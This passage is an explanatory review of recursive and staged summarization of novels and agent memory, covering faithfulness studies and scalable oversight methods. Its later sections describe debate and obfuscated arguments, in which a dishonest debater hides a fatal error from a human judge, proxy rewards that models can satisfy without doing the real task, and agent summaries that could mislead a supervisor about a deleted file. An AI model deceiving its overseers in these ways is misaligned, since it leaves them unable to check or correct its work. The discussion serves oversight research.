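Merges that received both summaries and extracted sentences had the highest PRISMA scores for novels. With both models, however, their precision was lower than that of plain merging, so the whole gain came from recall. Some of the extra facts may have been true but minor, so the lower precision doesn't prove that the summaries contained more false claims, but it gives no sign that they contained fewer. The results for court records are more encouraging. With the 8B model, adding extracted sentences to plain merging raised AlignScore from 72.9 to 79.4, PRISMA from 45.5 to 47.5, and precision from 55.1 to 56.3.

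Replacing the summaries entirely with retrieved source passages worked badly. Ou and Lapata found that these passages often contain many words about a single event, much of it casual dialogue or description, which leaves little room for the rest of the plot. Raising the limit per merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the 8B model's PRISMA score with retrieved passages from 23.3 to 27.9, still well below its score with plain merging.

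Citations were the least effective way to select text to accompany the summaries. They still help a person find the evidence for a claim, but the cited passage may not support it. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) trains models to compress evidence with references to blocks of the source. It describes such a failure and recommends stricter checks on names, numbers, negation and who said what.

Including source text in the merges only moderately increases the amount of text the model must process. In OpenAI's 2021 system, the input to the merges for an average book includes at most about 31,000 tokens of lower-level summaries, compared with 120,000 tokens for the book itself. Doubling the input to every merge by adding source text would therefore increase the total by about a fifth, not counting the earlier summaries supplied as context.

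### An audit of one novel

Ou and Lapata also checked five of the 70B model's summaries against a single book, Lucy Score's romance *Things We Hide from the Light*.

| What each merge receives | Correct | Contradicted by the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Summaries with citations | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| No merging (one pass, cut to fit) | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
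| Summaries (plain merging) | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Extracted sentences only | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

This is the most direct evidence that source text makes merged summaries more faithful, but it comes from one book. In the top row, 24 of 33 claims were correct, compared with 26 of 44 for plain merging. If the two methods were equally accurate and the claims independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

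A quotation can mislead when it loses its context, as in the summary made from extracted sentences alone. In that summary, the hero, police chief Nash Morgan, "posed a significant threat to women everywhere", which was probably a joke in the novel. The summary later names him alongside the villain, Duncan Hugo, as a danger to the community.

The most accurate summary never mentions the kidnapping that leads to the final showdown or Tate Dilton, the police officer who shot Nash. The plain merged summary is less accurate but includes both, so it might be more useful to someone who wants to know what happens in the book.

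### Asking a question at every step

Wu and colleagues added a question to every step of the tree. The model had to answer it from the text it was given or, if it found no answer, summarize whatever was relevant. The researchers read 100 final summaries produced this way and judged that 29 answered their question correctly, compared with 10 of the ordinary summaries. Another 8 gave a partial answer or enough information to infer one, compared with 12 of the ordinary summaries. The questions came from NarrativeQA, a dataset about books and film scripts. A substantial share seemed to be paired with the wrong text, so neither method could have answered them all.

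Giving the model a question to answer makes it clearer which details to keep. If it had to answer "How did Straker die?" at every step, it would produce "Someone murdered him" from the opening of "Silver Blaze" and "The horse kicked him" from the ending. Both answers would be more likely to stay in the summaries until the model merged them and could correct the first.

The method takes many steps because the program has to rerun the whole tree for each question. Ten questions about an average book would take about 2,240 steps. The method also depends on someone knowing what to ask, and a person who hasn't read "Silver Blaze" has no reason to ask about the dog.

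### Looking up another chapter

It would take less computation to query the text only when necessary, and only the relevant chapter. A model summarizing the conversation about the church living in *Pride and Prejudice* could look up who "him" refers to and find Wickham's name on an earlier page. Wu and colleagues did not build such a system, but they suggested that a model could learn how to divide up the task instead of following a fixed rule. They thought this might prevent some errors, but doubted that it would recover a theme built from many small details.

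Work on question answering suggests that looking up passages can give accurate answers while requiring the model to read much less text. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) describes a search that uses a document's structure to find relevant passages. With this search, a model correctly answered 81.0% of questions about short articles (5,000 to 7,000 tokens), compared with 70.4% with a plain search. The search supplied only about a quarter of each article, yet there was no statistically detectable difference in accuracy from giving the model the full article. On whole novels, the structured search did slightly better on questions that required information from many places, while the plain search did better on single facts.

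For summaries, the harder problem is knowing when to check the source. An unexplained pronoun gives a model a reason to check, but a plain statement that someone murdered Straker doesn't. A program could look up every important claim in the later chapters, but that would amount to checking the whole source.

### Dividing the work among several agents

*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) uses three agents, all running on the same language model. The first rewrites dialogue as third-person prose, the second summarizes eight scenes at a time, and the third shortens the result in up to ten rounds.

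Rewriting dialogue as reported speech could help with the confusion that long conversations cause. It also keeps a claim, such as Wickham's about Darcy, attached to its speaker. But if the first agent attributes a line to the wrong person, every later agent will work from the mistake. A section-level check would miss it unless the checker returned to the original dialogue.

In the shortening step, the agent also cannot use a novel's ending to correct the opening. For novels, this step works on pieces of about 300 words and stops before the summary falls below 1,300 words, so the beginning and end of the story never go through it together.

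Kim and Kim measured the factual accuracy of summaries of film scripts averaging about 40,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into facts and checked them against the script. In some versions, an agent revised the summary for accuracy one to three times.

| Score out of 100 | No revision | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merging | 81.05 | 85.94 | 88.94 | 93.31 |
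| NexusSum | 90.16 | 94.43 | 96.16 | 96.83 |

Three rounds of revision improved plain merging by more than switching to NexusSum did. The comparison between the two rows is uncertain because the merging scores come from an earlier study that used a different model. The gains from revision may also be inflated if the revising agent relied on the same kind of automatic check that produced the scores.

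Three experts on Korean television drama rated summaries of three shows on a five-point scale. NexusSum scored 4.0 for factual accuracy and 2.17 for readability, while summaries written in one pass scored 3.5 and 4.17. When another agent rewrote the NexusSum summaries to improve readability, their readability score rose to 3.67 but their accuracy score fell to 3.67. The experts noticed that the rewriting had added subjective interpretations of the characters' emotions. Three shows are too few for a reliable measurement, but the result suggests that polishing a summary can make it less faithful to the source.

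Other systems have agents question the draft. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), some agents write a 30-question quiz from the source and another tries to answer it using only the summary. Reviewers also compare the summary with the source, then debate and vote on any problem that only one of them has raised. The writers revise the draft, and the process repeats until nobody finds a problem or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. A quiz can expose an omission that a claim-by-claim check would miss. But by default all the agents use GPT-4o, so the reviewers may share the writers' misreadings. Wang and colleagues report better automatic scores and human ratings than earlier methods, though these measure overall quality as well as faithfulness.

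Revision can also make a summary worse. *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization* (2026) guards against this by having an evaluator compare each revision with the previous version and keep the better one.

### Reading the whole book in one pass

A model that receives the whole book has no merges to go wrong, and it can use the ending to interpret the beginning. Whether it does so depends on how well it handles long texts. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the trade-off as a product:

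```
quality kept = division × merging × passages
```

Each factor is at most 1. The first is the quality that would remain if the model handled every passage and merge as well as possible. It falls when the task depends on connections between passages, as with the quiet dog in "Silver Blaze". The other two account for quality lost to imperfect merging and to mistakes within passages. If the three factors were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the procedure would keep 77% of the quality of an ideal answer.

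Xu and colleagues prove that working in stages keeps more quality than reading in one pass once a text is long enough, provided that the loss from one pass grows faster than linearly with the text's length and the loss from stages does not. They define loss as the negative logarithm of the quality kept. The proof doesn't establish how long the text must be, and for a current model it could be longer than any novel. In their experiments, weaker models working in chunks often beat GPT-4o reading everything at once, but all the models date from 2024.

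Better instructions for the first round of summaries, which are made directly from the text, can prevent some of the loss. To find the second-smallest number in a long list that has been split into parts, you need the two smallest numbers from each part, because the answer could be either the smallest or the second-smallest in its part. Similarly, the instructions could ask for more than the final summary needs, such as who made each claim and which questions remain open.

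*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) compared the methods on large collections of news articles and conversations. One of the researchers picked the best and worst summaries for each of 62 collections, with ties allowed, without knowing which method had produced which summary.

| Method | Times best | Times worst |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the relevant documents, then summarize | 45 | 4 |
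| One pass | 28 | 10 |
| Running summary | 18 | 21 |
| Merging | 13 | 44 |

The ratings measure whether a summary contained the right information, not whether its claims were true. Merged summaries became more abstract at each level and often lost names and numbers. By an automatic measure, the best intermediate summaries contained more of the important information than either the final summary or the one written in a single pass, so the models had often included the right information and then dropped it. These collections are more repetitive than a novel, and some of the tasks specified a topic, which makes retrieval easier.

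For novels, Ou and Lapata's results don't clearly favour either method. Merging had better PRISMA scores and was almost level with one pass in the audit, but one pass was at a disadvantage because the program cut off the end of any book that didn't fit.

None of these comparisons uses a model from 2026. Models with million-token context windows can now read almost any novel uncut, which makes a fairer test possible, but no such test of faithfulness seems to have been published.

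Summarizing a text in one pass often takes less computation. OpenAI's 2021 system, which supplied earlier summaries as context, could process up to about 460,000 tokens for a 120,000-token book, although using larger passages reduces this overhead. Kim and Kim point out, however, that computation grows with the square of the text's length in a single pass but linearly in their staged method.

A single pass can also leave things out. Fu and colleagues suggest that Gemini failed to finish some summaries of *The Divine Comedy* because it tends to summarize chapter by chapter, and the poem has many chapters.

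The one-pass summary in Ou and Lapata's audit calls Duncan Hugo "the man who shot Nash", an error of the kind that section-level checks miss. The claim fits much of the book, because the police want Hugo for the attempted murder of an officer. But according to the expert's summary, Nash remembers during the final showdown that Dilton shot him. The one-pass summary includes nothing from that showdown, so the model probably never received those chapters. Ou and Lapata checked claims against the whole novel and still marked this one as correct.

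## Recursive summaries in AI oversight and agent memory

OpenAI's team worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The team was interested less in novels than in how people could supervise work too large to inspect. OpenAI presented the book project as a test of one approach, in which people judge small parts of the work and models help them with the rest.

### Supervising work too large to read

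Training a model on human feedback requires people to judge which of its answers are better. Wu and colleagues imagine a model that summarizes an entire sub-field of science. Judging its summaries fairly would take enormous time and expertise. Developers could reward something easier to measure, such as the accuracy of individual sentences, but the model might then do well on that measure and badly on the real task. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human feedback reliable as tasks become too difficult for people to check directly.

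The project's two managers, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had each led a 2018 paper proposing a method for this. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for copies of a model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with harder questions. In Leike's recursive reward modeling, people train models to help them evaluate answers, then use that help to train models on harder tasks. Raters got this kind of help from the lower-level book summaries, which they could use to judge a merge without reading the chapters it covered.

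Wu and colleagues simplified both ideas. In the general scheme, a model can choose the smaller questions. For a report on climate change, the first might be which interventions are promising, and the next how effective it is to reduce food waste. In the book system, a program instead divided the text by a fixed rule. They also started training with the passage summaries instead of the entire tree.

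The other simplification was to treat each summary as a separate task, with no reward passed between steps. The model was not penalized for a passage summary that satisfied its rater but caused errors when merged into the summary above it. "Someone murders John Straker" could earn full reward as a passage summary, however much it distorted the final one. If raters had judged every summary against the part of the book it covered, the reward for the final summary would have reflected the real goal.

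A model trained only on the first merge and the 10 to 13 passages below it summarized whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. This is promising for oversight because people could improve summaries of whole books without rating any summaries near the top of the tree. But training at the higher levels went badly, and the team could not explain why the last large model they trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before.

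### A capability result or an oversight experiment?

After publication, the forum reader who had pointed out Romeo's poison questioned the project's purpose. The reader found the paper more interesting as an advance in what models could do, and the usual incentives for building more capable systems seemed enough to explain it.

Christiano replied that it was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight. He cared that the amount of human data required does not grow with the length of the book, or grows only logarithmically, like the number of levels in the tree. He expected the method to produce worse summaries than training a model on whole books. But most concrete plans for overseeing powerful models seemed to need some form of recursion, and he thought the experiment could teach researchers how errors propagate through it.

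He also thought, in retrospect, that the team should probably have started with more complicated decompositions. For example, if a character appears in chapter 2 but not in the summary of chapter 1, the model should be able to query another model that has processed chapter 1 to identify the character. Without such methods, developers who could no longer supervise their systems directly would have to judge a plan by whether it earned a high reward when carried out, because nobody could tell beforehand whether it was good.

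The reader accepted the connection but thought that supervising such plans would be more like summarizing *Alice in Wonderland* with its pages torn out and shuffled. The objection has some force, because neighbouring pages of a novel usually belong together, so even a crude rule groups them sensibly, and many other tasks have no such order.

Christiano agreed that applying a model with a small context window to books was more about capabilities than alignment. For alignment, he would rather study how to oversee models on the longest texts they can handle. Models can now read whole novels, so the task no longer has to be split to fit a small context window, but people still read as slowly as before.

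### Errors that nobody can locate

Checking in sections doesn't save time if people check every section. Wu and colleagues estimated that a rater took 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that rate, doing both for each of the 200 passages in an average book would take over 13 hours, slightly longer than reading the book. People save time by checking a sample and relying on the model to do equally well elsewhere. If only one of a tree's 224 summaries contains an error, a person who checks ten at random has a 4.5% chance of picking it.

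The problem is worse when someone is trying to hide the error. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update*, before the book paper appeared. They were testing debate, a form of oversight in which two debaters defend opposing answers and a human judge examines only part of the argument. According to the version of their post recorded by BlueDot Narrated, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. They had no solution and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

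For example, some quick tests can prove that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a number is the product of two different large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 to its square root into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. An honest opponent can run the test and learn that the argument must be wrong, but doesn't know which claim is false.

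In this example the judge could also run the test. Most questions have no such test, so the judge has only the opponent's word that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could make the same claim about a long argument that is entirely correct.

The judge also cannot always ask for every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical work, points out that reasoning short enough for an AI to follow may become impossibly long when written in steps a person can judge. A debate could instead explore one path through a tree of smaller problems, but natural designs for this run into obfuscated arguments again, because a debater can divide the problem in a way that hides the flaw.

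Book summaries, like obfuscated arguments, are hard to check by sampling, but they differ in two ways. First, the program that divides a novel is not designed to hide anything. Second, an obfuscated argument contains at least one false step, which a checker with enough time would find, whereas the false account of Straker's death can pass every section-level check, so more checks of that kind would not help.

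A commenter on the later work suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in recognizable circumstances, since the chance of error has to be spread over many steps. Hidden errors in summaries may be similarly limited to recognizable circumstances. A supervisor who knows that a text is a mystery, or that its narrator lies, has reason to check the important claims against the whole source.

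### False claims in a research agent's notes

Research agents create a similar problem without a fixed tree. They plan a search, read what they find, summarize it and use the summary to plan the next search. The January 2026 study *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* tested six of these agents on 100 questions. The researchers reconstructed each session from what the system displayed on its web page, then used language models to split it into individual claims and actions. They checked the claims against the documents the agent had retrieved. Depending on the system, about 10% to 15% of claims had no support, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong document.

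To find chains of errors, the researchers linked two false claims when a model judged with high confidence that one implied the other. They also linked a false claim to a later action that relied on it. Only Google's system, OpenAI's and an open-source one from Salesforce displayed enough of their work for this. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that started chains came in the first third of the session.

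An early error has more time to lead to others, which makes that figure less striking. If two linked errors fell at random points in a session, the earlier one would be in the first third 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)²). For a random chain of three, the figure would be 70%. So the result shows that chains often begin early, but not that agents are especially error-prone at the start or that their early errors are unusually likely to cause others. Salesforce's agent had fewer early source errors, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third.

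The links also don't prove that one error caused another. Two false claims might both come from the same misread web page, and the researchers describe the links as potential dependencies. They also counted planned actions separately and found that between 0.2% and 1.8% were based on an earlier false claim. This is a small share, though one bad search can affect everything the agent reads afterwards.

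None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the researchers chose 75 questions on which two other agents had made the most errors and added 25 that they had altered so that they had no answer. Their checker scored 95.2% on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% on a scientific one, so some of its verdicts on the agents were probably wrong.

Two other findings suggest why an agent may fail to correct itself. The agents made less use of documents they found late in a session, even when those documents were more relevant. They also tended to overlook information that appeared in only a few places. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. An agent researching Straker's death might find a dozen reports that he was murdered and overlook the single report that the horse killed him.

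The checking method avoids one weakness of section-level checks. When no document supported an intermediate claim, the researchers' program compared it only with earlier claims that had passed a check against the documents, not with all of the agent's notes. A false note could therefore support a later one only if the checker had already missed the error.

### When a useful summary contains invented text

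An agent's memory can also be a single running summary. The November 2026 paper *MaxIM* describes a system in which one model rewrites a short summary each time new text arrives, and another model uses it to answer questions or talk to a user. Rewarding the first model only for the second one's success does not penalize invented details that leave that success unaffected. Suppose the question is who bought Clara's house. "Clara sold the house to her brother" answers it, and so does "Clara sold the house to her brother and wept as she signed." If Clara never wept, the second summary is unfaithful but just as useful for answering the question. Because the answer takes only a few words, the model can fill the rest of the summary with anything plausible.

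The researchers therefore added a consistency reward, calculated from the probability of each token in the new summary:

```
consistency = average over the summary's tokens of
    log P(token, given the previous summary and the new text)
  − log P(token, given neither)
```

A separate model estimates the probabilities. A token scores well if the input makes it more likely, as with the name of a character who has just appeared. Invented text that would be equally likely without the input adds nothing to the score. The researchers rejected the reverse measure, how well someone could reconstruct the input from the summary, because adding a false sentence to true ones might not lower that score.

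This reward is for passing a section-level check, but the researchers used a stricter whole-source check in their evaluation. GPT-4.1 compared each claim in the final summary with everything the summarizing model had read. The tests used 338 scientific papers, each read in up to 25 pieces, and 500 conversations with a simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the summaries.

| Training | Papers: supported | Papers: contradicted | Conversations: supported | Conversations: contradicted |
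|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 98.0% | 0.5% | 84.4% | 11.0% |
| Imitating sample summaries | 75.0% | 11.6% | 83.7% | 9.0% |
| Rewards without consistency | 98.4% | 0.6% | 89.8% | 6.5% |
| All rewards | 97.5% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 4.3% |

In conversations, the consistency reward cut the share of contradicted claims by about a third and raised the average number of supported claims per summary from 22 to 40. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that the number of contradicted claims stayed at about two per summary.

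For papers, the reward helped the summaries keep useful information. The average score rose from 51.5% to 66.4% on a test that gave one point for a correct answer, gave nothing for declining to answer, and deducted a third of a point for a wrong answer. The reward did not improve faithfulness, which was already high.

The 98% in the first row shows that a model can revise a running summary up to 25 times without filling it with errors. But scientific papers, unlike mysteries, rarely mislead readers at the start and reveal the truth at the end. A novel split into small passages also needs many more revisions.

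Imitation did much worse on papers, which the researchers attribute to errors that built up over successive updates. The sample summaries may have contributed, because the model that wrote them was given the whole paper up to that point, while the model trained on them was given only its previous summary and the next piece. Copying the samples could have taught it to state details that were missing from its input.

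Inaccurate summaries can leave users less satisfied than no summary at all. GPT-4.1 rated simulated users' satisfaction at 8.58 out of 10 when the assistant had only the latest messages and no summary. The rating fell to 8.28 with summaries from a model rewarded only for accuracy at the end of the conversation, compared with 8.63 for MaxIM. The final summaries were almost equally accurate, at 8.79 and 9.00 out of 10. The researchers attribute the difference in satisfaction to errors earlier in the conversations, which checking only the final summary would not have penalized.

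### Whether the original is still available

AI oversight and agent memory systems differ from recursive book summaries in how a false statement in a summary affects later input, and in whether there is any way to trace a summary back to the original material.

| System | Effect of a false statement on later input | Access to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Book tree | The remaining passages stay the same | The book still exists, but a plain merge does not use it |
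| Research agent | The agent may search for different things | The agent can usually reopen a document or search again |
| Running summary of a paper | The remaining text stays the same | The summarizing model cannot go back |
| Running summary of a conversation | The assistant may reply differently, which changes what the user says next | Only if the system stores the conversation and lets the model search it |

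A reader can trace a claim in a tree of book summaries down to its source, but each update to a running summary replaces the previous version. Unless the system saves the old versions or the original record, there may be nothing left to check a claim against. *MaxIM* notes that the model also cannot recover a detail dropped from the summary unless it appears again.

When an assistant summarizes a conversation rather than a novel, the user can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. But the user has to notice, and a false note may influence many replies before one is obviously wrong.

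A person who supervises an agent through summaries of its activity can check them against the full log if it is stored, but needs a reason to open it. If a summary wrongly reports that the agent deleted a file, the supervisor will probably check the log and find the mistake. If the agent did delete the file but the summary describes a routine clean-up, the supervisor may not open the log.
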